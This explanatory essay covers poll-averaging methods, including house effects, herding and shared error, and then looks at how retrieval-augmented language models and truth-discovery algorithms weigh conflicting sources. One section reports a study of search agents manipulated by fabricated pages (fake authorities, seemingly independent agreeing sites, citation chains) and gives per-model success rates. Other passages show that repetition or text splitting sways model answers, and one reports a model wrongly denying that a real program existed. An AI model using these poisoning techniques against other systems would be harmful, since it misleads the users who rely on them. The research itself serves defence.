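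Jackman anchored the model by requiring the estimated path of opinion to end at the actual election result, and warned that without this constraint the model "unravels". The governing Coalition won 52.7% of the two-party vote, which counts supporters of small parties under whichever of the two main sides they ranked higher. Measured against that result, the five companies' house effects averaged −2.8 points.

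In a version of the paper written before the election, Jackman had assumed that the pollsters were right on average. That assumption would have put the Coalition at about 49.9% on election day, slightly behind. It would also have misjudged which companies leaned. The right-hand column below subtracts the average house effect from each company's own:

| Pollster | House effect measured against the election | House effect measured against the other pollsters |
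|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −2.9 |

Galaxy turned out to be almost exactly right, although before the election it would have looked like the pollster most slanted toward the Coalition, and Newspoll would have looked neutral. The estimates have margins of error of roughly 2 points, but the gap between Galaxy and the two worst pollsters is much larger.

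The Australian polling blog post *More on house effects over time* (2012) describes the two ways to calibrate Jackman's model as absolute, against a known election outcome, and relative, against the average of the other pollsters. During a campaign, only the relative method is available unless the averager uses information from past elections. Jackman suggests applying house effects from one election to polls for the next, which works if pollsters and their errors stay the same. Silver Bulletin uses past elections less directly, by measuring other pollsters' lean against highly rated, nonpartisan firms whose ratings come largely from earlier elections.

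### Trump's approval rating in 2025

No election result shows whether presidential approval polls were right, so they are a good test of what the correction can do without a known result. In June 2025, G. Elliott Morris, who runs the polling average at Strength In Numbers, analysed Donald Trump's approval rating in an article there, *How to rig a polling average*. Eight firms that at least sometimes worked for Republican clients, or that Morris considers partisan, had published many of the polls. Over the previous month, their net approval results (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) were 9 points more favourable to Trump than those of other pollsters.

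Morris then ran the same average with and without house effects. Trump's net rating was −9 with them (44% approved, 53% disapproved) and −7 without them (45% and 52%). The difference is small, but removing house effects moved the date his rating turned negative from mid-February to mid-March. When Morris also dropped the adjustments for polling method, population and extra noise, the net rating rose to −4.

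The gap between the eight firms and the rest had appeared only in mid-April. Morris couldn't rule out that some of the firms had changed their methods, but he thought it more likely that their methods were slow to pick up changes in opinion and that the most pro-Trump firms were publishing more.

Decision Desk HQ (DDHQ), an election data company, runs an average that takes account of how recent a poll is and whether a campaign commissioned it, but not of house effects. In early June its average briefly showed a positive rating for Trump, 9 points above the low in April. It had added three favourable polls in the first five days of June, from RMG Research, Quantus Insights and Rasmussen Reports. An average by VoteHub that used only nonpartisan polls didn't move in that period. The rise in DDHQ's average looks very much like what happens when pollster C publishes three times.

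DDHQ argues, in a defence Morris quotes, that the various ways of adjusting polls are all valid but involve "many subjective decisions", some made without enough data to justify them. It wants a simple average that represents the available polls and that ordinary readers can interpret. Morris answers that most readers interpret a rise in such an average as a rise in Trump's popularity. Morris also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Strength In Numbers competes with DDHQ for readers.

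DDHQ's point is good when applied to the level. No vote ever showed whether −9 or −7 was closer to the truth, and Morris's evidence for the lower figure, that it fit the anti-Trump protests and Democratic rallies, is weak because protesters aren't a sample of the public. The point is much weaker when applied to the trend, because an averager can remove a false swing without deciding which pollster is right, as when the three-pollster average stayed at 46 either way.

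### Ratings, penalties and exclusion

Averagers also decide how much weight to give each poll. A pollster rating is a reliability score based mainly on how close a firm's past polls came to election results. The basic measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the winning margin in a firm's final polls and the actual margin. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, calculated it for five national firms in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had listed as toss-ups before the November 2026 election. The New York Times/Siena poll had the smallest error, at 2.1 points, and Emerson had the largest, at 7.15.

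Small samples make such rankings unreliable. The Times/Siena figure covers six races and Emerson's covers four, including Texas, where nearly every pollster missed badly. A rating that doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each race gives firms lower scores for polling the hard ones.

A plain error score also combines a pollster's consistent lean with its random error, which an averager should treat differently. One firm's polls might always be 3 points too Republican, give or take 1, while another's have no lean but are typically off by 3 in either direction. The two firms have similar error scores, but the first firm's polls are much more useful after correction for house effects. Weights should therefore depend on the error that remains after correction. They also depend on sample size and date, and Silver Bulletin divides a frequent pollster's total weight among its polls so that the most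 prolific firms don't dominate the average.

Silver Bulletin found that presidential polls with partisan sponsors typically exaggerate the margin of the sponsor's candidate by about 3 points, and it treats such polls as "guilty until proven innocent". In the partial pooling formula, this means moving the estimate of the pollster's lean toward 3 points instead of zero. With the spread and noise used above, a sponsored pollster whose first poll exactly matched the average would still get an estimated lean of 2.1 points, and it would take a run of neutral results to bring that estimate close to zero.

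The exaggeration can arise even when every poll is conducted honestly. A poll of 800 people has a standard error of about 3.5 points on the margin between two candidates. If a campaign runs three sound polls of that size and publishes only the best result, the published margin will be about 3 points too favourable on average. A check of the published poll's method would find nothing wrong, because the distortion comes from withholding the other two polls.

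Silver Bulletin applies the penalty to the sponsor, not the firm, since many firms work for both partisan and nonpartisan clients. The exception is the Trafalgar Group, which it always treats as Republican because the firm has failed to disclose its clients.

Some averagers exclude certain firms entirely. Strength In Numbers excludes Rasmussen Reports because Morris doubts that it measures opinion in good faith, and Stevenson ranked only firms that VoteHub graded C or higher. Exclusion makes sense if a firm might invent numbers or change its lean at will, because adjusting for a house effect can only correct a lean that stays constant. But the averager then loses any information the firm's polls contain about changes in opinion, and won't notice if the firm turns out to be right.

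### Herding

Pollsters can also lean toward each other, which is called herding. A pollster that herds adjusts an unusual result toward the existing average or doesn't publish it, because a miss hurts a firm less when other firms miss too. Herding makes an average look more certain while adding little information, and it hides house effects by shrinking the differences between pollsters that reveal them.

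Analysts look for herding by checking whether polls agree too well. If each poll has 800 respondents, chance alone should put more than half of them over 2 points away from the true margin. The odds against ten such polls all falling within 2 points of it by luck would be about 5,000 to 1.

Close agreement doesn't prove that firms looked at each other's numbers, though, because they may have weighted their samples to the same targets. Many firms weight to match the last presidential result or a fixed share of Democrats and Republicans. Morris points out that this is a legitimate way to reduce noise between surveys, and that combining it with cheap online samples can produce "weirdly stable" results. The averager has much the same problem either way, because the polls provide less independent information than their number implies.

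An average can't recover a result that a pollster never published or undo an undisclosed adjustment. The best available response is to assume a higher correlation between polls and report a wider margin of error.

### Partisan polls in bulk

Leaning polls shift a raw average by their share of the weight times their distance from the other polls. If polls from partisan firms have a third of the weight and differ from the rest by 9 points, the average moves by 3 points. If they differ by only 1 point, it moves by a third of a point. Counting partisan polls is therefore not enough to show that they distorted an average.

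This may explain why accounts of the 2022 midterms differ. The New York Times concluded in its review that partisan polls had overwhelmed the traditional ones in key states. Scher argues in *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?* (2026) that polls from Republican-affiliated firms didn't diverge much from others in past elections. Both could be right if the large gaps were confined to a few states, because the distortion there would have been hard to see in a national comparison.

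In September 2024 Silver Bulletin estimated that Rasmussen's polls put Kamala Harris's margin 2.6 points lower than the average poll did, and that Trafalgar's polls put it 2.7 points lower. It corrected for both differences and reported that an average using only the top-rated firms would have come out about the same, so the partisan polls hardly affected its average.

Correcting for pollsters' leans probably made the 2024 average slightly worse. The final national averages had Harris about a point ahead, and Trump won by about 1.5. A poll that leaned 2.6 points toward Trump would have shown him ahead by about 1.6, which was almost exactly right, and subtracting the lean would have put Harris ahead instead. The polls had also understated Trump in 2016 and 2020. When most pollsters err in one direction, a firm that always leans the other way comes closer to the result without having better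 information, so 2024 doesn't show that Rasmussen or Trafalgar had better methods.

In the 2026 midterms, polls understated Democrats overall for the first time since 2012. According to Scher, Republican-affiliated firms supplied most of the polls in some Senate races, but by late October their results weren't diverging from those of unaffiliated firms. Democrats then did much better than either group had found. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the Democratic lead in the national House vote at about 9 points in late polls and about 14 in the results then coming in.

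Correcting for house effects didn't stop polling averages from understating the Democrats' lead in the 2026 midterms. Silver Bulletin, which makes this correction, had Democrats 8.9 points ahead in its final average, against roughly 13 in the early count (Rothschild, 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*). *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared results with averages from Silver Bulletin, FiftyPlusOne and RealClearPolitics, and found that, taken together, they generally understated the Democrats' advantage. RealClearPolitics, which doesn't correct for house effects, also did badly in individual races. In Texas, its average had the Democratic Senate candidate 2.6 points ahead, and the candidate won by about 12 (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*).

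Rasmussen Reports' *Generic Congressional Ballot* showed Democrats leading by 6 points in its last poll, the day before the election. Adding the 2.6-point correction that Silver Bulletin had estimated in 2024 raises the lead to 8.6, almost identical to Silver Bulletin's average. The correction removed the difference between Rasmussen and the other pollsters but couldn't remove the error they shared, so the corrected lead was still about 5 points off.

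Some firms with partisan ties did better than well-known neutral ones. InsiderAdvantage, one of Morris's eight, had an average error of 4.9 points in Stevenson's ranking, compared with 7.15 for Emerson, though each polled only four of the races. RMG Research, whose 2025 poll for a pro-Trump website had helped push DDHQ's average upward, placed in the top five of AtlasIntel's ranking of final national House polls. AtlasIntel compiled that ranking the day after the election, using its own projection of the final result, and put itself first. Its last poll, which had Democrats 14.1 points ahead, was still close to the result by any count. An average that treated AtlasIntel's distance from other pollsters as a lean would have adjusted an accurate poll toward a wrong consensus.

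The forecasts don't allow a clean comparison of methods either. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) grades Morris's own FiftyPlusOne forecast against its competitors. FiftyPlusOne had given Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, compared with 96% from Silver Bulletin and 84% from DDHQ. House effects may not explain DDHQ's lower figure, since VoteHub, which had kept partisan polls out of its 2025 approval average, had the second-lowest, at 89%. Forecasts also depend on much besides a polling average, and this was only one election.

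### The error every pollster shares

The 2026 miss came mostly from an error that pollsters shared, which a correction that compares pollsters with each other can't detect. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied 608 state races and found about 2 points of shared error, with 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. The pollsters' stated 95% margins of error covered the true result in only 73% of Senate polls. In states that elected a senator and a governor in the same year, the shared errors in the two races had a correlation of 0.45, so polls of one race can't serve as an independent check on the other.

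These figures refer to a candidate's share of the two-party vote. A 2-point error in that share is a 4-point error in the margin, because one candidate's gain is the other's loss. The 5-point miss in the 2026 House vote was therefore only a little worse than the error that polls in a typical Senate race have in common. Morris similarly found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across individual races and the national House vote, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998.

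Two explanations for 2026 involve methods that many pollsters use. Morris blames turnout models, the rules pollsters use to decide which respondents will vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. This suggests that the polls reached a representative group, but that the usual rules, especially those based on past voting, then gave too much weight to the wrong respondents. The test comes from one polling operation and can't detect every way a sample might be unrepresentative.

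In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe and Foley point to weighting by past vote as a source of bias. Pollsters ask people how they voted in 2024 and adjust the sample until the answers match the actual result. By 2026 some disappointed Trump voters no longer said they had voted for him, so the adjustment gave extra weight to those who still said so, who were more loyal to the party. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate that this made a typical poll about 2 points too favourable to Republicans, or 1 point on a more cautious reading of the data.

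Many pollsters had adopted this kind of weighting because they had understated Trump's support. Rothschild cites a Pew analysis that found nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 used party affiliation or past vote. Correcting for earlier misses may therefore have contributed to the next shared error. An averager who shifts every poll by the size of the last miss runs the same risk. Moving the 2026 averages about 2.5 points toward Republicans to make up for 2024 would have turned a 5-point miss into a 7.5-point miss.

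A shared error does less harm to estimates of trends, but only while the error stays constant. If all polls are 3 points too low in both September and October, the change they show between the two months is still correct. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues make this point for campaigns that mainly want to know whether they are gaining or losing ground.

For the level, they recommend that pollsters add the historical size of the shared error to their margins. In a Senate race with 20 polls, the errors specific to each poll nearly average out, leaving a margin of about ±1.2 points on a candidate's share. Including a shared error of the usual size widens that margin to about ±5, and another hundred polls would barely narrow it.

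## How do language models weigh conflicting documents when left to themselves?

A poll averager chooses rules for weighting polls before the next poll arrives. Most RAG systems have no such rules for web pages and leave the weighting to the language model. What the model learned in training then determines how much each page counts, which researchers can only infer by changing the pages and seeing how the answers change.

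### Paraphrases against separate documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a dataset for testing how language models weigh conflicting documents. It has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. Naphade gave the models only the most relevant paragraph of each document, without its web address or date, so they had little information about each source beyond the text.

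Naphade asked four models the questions without any documents, then gave them more and more documents that contradicted their answers, up to ten. The documents were different ones from the web in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changed its answer. The flip threshold is the average number of documents needed to change an answer, counting only the questions on which the answer changed.

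| Model | Flip rate, distinct documents | Flip rate, paraphrases | Threshold, distinct documents | Threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often for paraphrases, although ten rewordings of a page contain no more evidence than the page itself.

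The average threshold was lower for distinct documents, meaning fewer of them were enough to change an answer, but this may not mean they are more persuasive than paraphrases. The threshold leaves out questions on which the answer never changed, so the two columns average over different questions. Paraphrases changed more answers, and the additional ones were probably the hardest to change, which would raise the average for paraphrases. For Gemini, the whole gap would disappear if the additional 12% of questions took about 6.5 paraphrases each and the other questions took no more paraphrases than distinct documents.

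That explanation is incomplete, because Naphade found distinct documents more effective when the model had only one or two. With a single document, neither condition has repeated anything yet, so any difference must have another cause, perhaps that paraphrasing makes a text less clear.

The flip rates are also an imperfect comparison, because GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average and the model may have seen more paraphrases than distinct documents. I'd therefore put little weight on the exact gap between the two rates. The paraphrase thresholds of around 2 are better evidence for a repetition effect, since many answers changed only after the second or a later rewording, which added no new information.

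Real searches usually return pages on both sides of a question, which makes models less likely to change their answers. When Naphade gave the models all the documents for a question, they changed their original answers only 10% to 22% of the time. In another test, the models began with one document on each side, and additional documents then changed fewer answers than before. For Llama, the effect of paraphrases also shrank faster than the effect of distinct documents. In the smaller models, paraphrases still sometimes had the larger effect.

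A model's own account of which document most affected its answer is weak evidence. Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer the most, then removed each one in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so Llama's answers carried some information.

### When copies make no difference

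Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found almost no effect of repetition. They asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could not have learned about in training. Each model received between one and five documents, and every document contained enough information to answer the question. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

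| Documents supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five identical copies | 72.1% |
| Five paraphrases | 71.6% |
| Five documents in different genres | 87.8% |

In all four models, using two to five copies or paraphrases of a document instead of the single original changed the share of correct answers by at most 4 percentage points.

The two studies measured different things. In Ross and colleagues' test, no document contradicted another, so a model mostly went wrong by failing to find the answer in the text. A second copy of a misread page wouldn't fix that error, but a page that explained the same fact differently might. GroupQA's questions are contested, and its documents competed with an answer the model already favoured. Copies can add weight to a claim without adding information, but a test with no rival claims can't detect this.

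Ross and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems choose more varied documents. This is good advice when the sources are honest, but a strategic source can write in all five genres they tested: news, social media, corporate pages, encyclopedia entries and blogs.

### What counts as one piece of evidence

A system's designers can change a source's weight just by changing how they divide up its text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words of argument for one side of a question, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. In a second test, merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by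 9 to 32 points. Splitting still raised the probability when they padded both versions to the same length and number of slots.

Four polls of 1,000 people by one firm give about as much information as a single poll of 4,000, and an average that weights by sample size can give both the same total weight. But these models gave the same material more weight when it was split into more pieces. A RAG system that cuts long pages into passages may therefore unintentionally favour publishers of long pages.

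Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repeated text from agreement between sources. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with a government agency behind one version and social media users behind the other. When each version appeared once, the models generally favoured the government's. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

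- **One user, shown twice:** this moved the models' answers by 30 points on average, enough to reverse the preference for the government.
- **Two users, each shown separately:** the shift was 34 points, which also reversed it.
- **Two users named above one copy of the text:** the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

The models thus responded strongly to seeing the text twice and only slightly to a second person agreeing with it. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preference between sources. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small model to give the same answer whether or not a text appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the repetition effect by 79% in one comparison while keeping 72.5% of the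 model's original preference.

The order of the documents also matters, though less consistently. In Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented disputes between two observers. Qwen3.5-9B favoured the first report by about 21 points, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B favoured the later one by 44 points. For GPT-6 Sol, the order made almost no difference. Because the effect varies between models, nobody can correct for it in general without knowing which model will read the pages. Shuffling the pages several times and combining the answers would reduce the effect, but would require running the model more often.

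### One publisher posing as three sources

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested repetition and order in a more realistic setting. They gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched the web through a system that attacked them by replacing one or three of the top ten results with fabricated pages promoting a product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that product or service.

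Each request had six versions of the attack. The table shows the attack's overall success rate against some of the models and the rates for the three versions that worked best. The first used a single page made to look like an authoritative institution's. The second used three seemingly unrelated pages that agreed with each other. The third used a fake authority, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both.

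| Model | All attacks | One fake authority | Three agreeing pages | Chain of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The overall rates look lower partly because the other three versions, which hid text in a page or put the claim only in the search snippet, rarely worked. None of the six worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

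Chen and colleagues then varied the number of fake pages for Gemini 3 Flash. One, two and three pages that looked like different sources succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time. Repeating the same institutional page made no difference, and neither did moving the fake pages up or down the results. These last two findings appear to conflict with the repetition and order effects in the other experiments. One likely reason is that the agent could see titles and web addresses, which make a repeated page easier to recognise. The findings also come from a single model.

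A publisher trying to sway a language model may gain nothing by posting the same page three times, but it can count as three publishers if it gives each page its own site name and style.

These rates cover only cases where the fabricated pages had already reached the top of the results, which is often the hard part of an attack. They also don't measure whether a model weighs evidence well, because a model can resist false pages by distrusting almost everything. Chen and colleagues saw this when they asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. Even with no fake pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied in 8 of 10 cases that OpenClaw or a way to get such add-ons existed. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, recommended an invented add-on in all 10 cases when there were three fake pages. A prompt telling models to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims lowered the attacks' success rate for the three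 models tested with it, but Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the target in 24.6% of attacks.

### Source names and track records

Early evidence suggested that signs of credibility had little effect on models' answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers. Models more often gave the answer supported by the passage that was more relevant to the question. Even adding a line saying that the passage was about the question made models more likely to give its answer, while adding scientific references or a more neutral tone generally didn't.

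Wan and colleagues did not show the models who published each passage. When Schuster and colleagues named the sources, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The agencies and newspapers were invented, so the models relied on what such names usually stand for. That is only a rough guide to reliability, partly because a strategic source can choose a respectable name for its site.

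Pollster ratings measure past accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models would use a source's track record if given one. Two observers gave conflicting reports. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked the models which observer had the better record and, separately, which report the evidence supported. They then swapped the records and left everything else the same.

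| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Change in answers after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which observer had been more accurate, but only some consistently used that information. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a similar gap for false claims. Most models identified planted claims as fake when asked directly, yet the claims still influenced their rankings.

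Instructions can narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the observers' records just before the question and added a rule to consider reliability, independence and timing. They tested two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point in one model and 5 in the other to about 65 in both.

The researchers had put track records in those models' prompts. In the default design, a model receives the pages without a count of how often each publisher has been right. It may have learned something about well-known outlets in training, but not about a site that appeared last week. Poll averagers keep a record of each pollster's accuracy from one election to the next, whereas the model doesn't update a score when a site's claim turns out to be false.

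Language models fail to discount copies for a similar reason. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that two reports came from separate original records instead of a shared one, GPT-5.4's choices moved by 75 points, GPT-6 Sol's by 42 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27. These models can take shared origins into account when told about them, but a system would first have to detect the copies.

The default also has no correction for lean like the house-effect adjustment that poll averagers make. A language model might give a slanted page less weight, but the system gives it no estimate of how far the publisher leans or in which direction. If all the retrieved pages lean the same way, discounting them all equally doesn't change their relative weights, so the answer can keep the same slant.

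## Can a system work out which sources are reliable by comparing them with one another?

A RAG system rarely has anything like an election result to check its sources against, but it often has several sources that answer the same questions. Truth discovery methods use the agreements and conflicts between these answers to estimate which answers are true and how accurate each source is. These methods work well when sources make their mistakes independently, but they can do worse than a plain vote when sources coordinate.

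### Voting and scoring in turns

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and treat the answer with the largest total as true.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match these results.
4. Turn the scores into new weights.
5. Repeat the voting and scoring until the results stop changing.

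The statisticians Dawid and Skene used this kind of reasoning in 1979 to estimate how often individual doctors made errors, without knowing the correct answers. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, applied it to websites that contradict each other. In 2015 Google researchers proposed Knowledge-Based Trust, which scores websites by the accuracy of their facts instead of by the links pointing to them.

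*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the procedure with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Truth discovery picks Hawaii because the source that lists it is more accurate about the other politicians.

With so few sources, though, the result can depend on luck. The sources list three different birthplaces for Gandhi, so the first vote on that question is a tie. Suppose a source's weight is three times its score minus one, which gives no weight to a source that guesses at random among three answers. If the tie goes to the correct answer, Porbandar, the source with Hawaii gets a weight of 1.5 and the two sources with Kenya get 1.0 between them, so Hawaii wins the next vote. If the tie goes to Mumbai, these weights are reversed and Kenya wins. In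 that case, the procedure ends up rating the source with Mumbai and Kenya as perfectly accurate, and changes its answer for George Washington's birthplace from Virginia to Maryland. A single tie matters less with more sources and questions, but the early votes still strongly influence the final scores.

### A separate answer from each source

Hwang and colleagues built truth discovery into a RAG system called reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG). RA-RAG searches each source's documents separately and has the language model answer the question from that source alone, rather than putting all the retrieved passages into one prompt. Each source gets one answer however many documents it has published, which removes the advantage of flooding as long as the system knows which documents come from the same publisher.

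The model can also answer "I don't know", but language models often fill gaps from memory. When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B irrelevant documents, it still produced the correct answer 26% of the time and made up an answer 23% of the time. A source could then gain or lose credit for claims it had never published. RA-RAG uses a second model to check whether the documents support the answer, and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know". This cut both rates below 5%. Another model groups answers by meaning, so that "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as votes for the same answer.

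RA-RAG scores the sources in advance on a set of test questions, of which there were 200 in the experiments. A source's score w is the share of its answers that match the weighted vote, leaving out every "I don't know". Its weight is

v = N·w − 1

where N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, normally the number of sources. A source that picked at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time and get a weight of zero. One that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

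To answer a question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four sources have given a supported answer. It then takes a weighted vote among those four. With 1,000 sources, this required about 9 model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Always using the four highest-scoring sources, even when they had nothing relevant, gave an accuracy of 68.9%. Scoring the 1,000 sources beforehand took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

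In the hardest test, Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, each with documents on 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and dishonest ones 10%. The table shows the share of correct answers from Llama 3 8B on one set of questions. The last column gives the result for a vote that uses the sources' true reliability, which a real system wouldn't know.

| Dishonest sources among the nine | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliability |
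|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as the ideal vote even when seven of the nine sources were dishonest. Much of this success comes from how the simulated sources lied. The researchers generated nine wrong answers for each question, and each dishonest source picked one at random, independently of the others. With seven dishonest sources, the correct answer gets 1.5 votes on average and each wrong answer gets about 0.4. Over 200 questions, this difference is enough to reveal the reliable sources. If the seven had always chosen the same wrong answer, it would have averaged about 3.8 votes, but Hwang and colleagues did not test that case.

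The scoring was tested on three real sources: two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. For each claim, the system searched Google News for answers about whether it was true and compared the ones it found.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that were true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
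| Account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are close and put the sources in the right order. But the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the system had plenty of reporting to compare them with. It did worse on the recent posts from X, which other sources had covered less. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle on specialised topics for the same reason. These are also the topics on which a strategic source can most easily supply the majority of the answers.

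### Three coordinated sources against two honest ones

Suppose five sources answer 10 questions. Two are honest and get everything right. The other three coordinate, answering six questions correctly and agreeing on a false answer to each of the other four.

The coordinated sources win the first vote on every disputed question by 3 to 2. The procedure then treats their false answers as true, so they score 1.0 and the honest sources score 0.6. Under RA-RAG's formula with N = 5, each coordinated source gets a weight of 5 × 1.0 − 1 = 4 and each honest one gets 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. The false answer wins the next vote by 12 to 4, so its share of the weight rises from 60% to 75%. Further rounds don't change the result.

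If the three sources tell just as many lies but choose different ones, the outcome is the opposite:

| | Same false answer | Three different false answers |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 3 for the false answer, 2 for the truth | 2 for the truth, 1 for each false answer |
| Score of each honest source | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Score of each dishonest source | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second vote | 12 for the false answer, 4 for the truth | 8 for the truth, 2 for each false answer |

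The coordinated sources win only because they won the first vote. If the procedure had started by trusting the honest sources, it would have scored them 1.0 and the coordinated ones 0.6, and the true answers would have kept winning by 8 to 6. The same answers therefore support two opposite conclusions, each consistent with its own scores. Poll averagers have this problem before an election, when they can see how far pollsters differ but not which of them is right.

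Suppose someone checks the answer to one disputed question and the system uses this anchor to set its starting weights. The honest sources then start with weights of 4 and the coordinated ones with −1, and the system answers all four disputed questions correctly. Checking one of the six undisputed questions changes nothing, because every source got it right. Li and colleagues report in their survey that even a small set of known answers can improve truth discovery. To catch a strategic source, though, the set has to include questions on which the source has a reason to mislead.

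Most truth discovery methods also assume that a source is equally accurate on every question. A state news agency may be accurate about football results but slanted about a border dispute. If it has no stake in 190 of 200 test questions, it can answer those correctly, lie on the other ten and still score 0.95. Some methods score each source separately by topic, but each score is then based on fewer answers, and a coalition can still be the majority within a topic.

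Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, measured the effect of a coalition using real listings from 895 online bookstores, which often disagree about who wrote a book. They added fake sources to 100 books whose authors were known, then ran four truth discovery methods. All the fake sources for a book gave the same wrong author in the first four columns of results, while each gave a different wrong author in the last column.

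| Method | 1 fake source | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1 to 10, different wrong authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthFinder | 53% | 47% | 12% | 1% | 53% |
| ACCU | 53% | 53% | 29% | 6% | 53% |
| CATD | 55% | 55% | 42% | 10% | 55% |
| CRH | 58% | 59% | 59% | 23% | 58% |

Ten fake sources did no harm when they contradicted each other, but they made three of the methods almost useless when they agreed. For the typical book, only four honest stores listed the correct authors in the same form, so a handful of fake stores that agreed could outvote them.

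On a second dataset, in which about 20 people had labelled each item, weighting by reliability helped when there were few fakes. With five coordinated fakes per item, ACCU labelled every item correctly, because sources that keep losing votes get low scores. With ten per item, ACCU and CATD got every item wrong and scored 29 points below a plain vote. Reweighting gives more influence to whichever side is ahead, so it helps against a small coalition but strengthens a large one.

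### Using shared mistakes to find copies

One fix is to detect sources that copy from each other and give them less weight. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to how a teacher spots cheating on a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same wrong answers have probably copied, while shared correct answers may only mean that both studied.

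Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava set out the mathematics in *Data Fusion* (2015), having first published it in 2009. Two independent sources that are each right with probability 0.8 will both give the true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They will both be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the question has one true answer and ten equally likely false ones, two wrong sources will pick the same false answer one time in ten, so the probability that both sources give the same false answer is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004.

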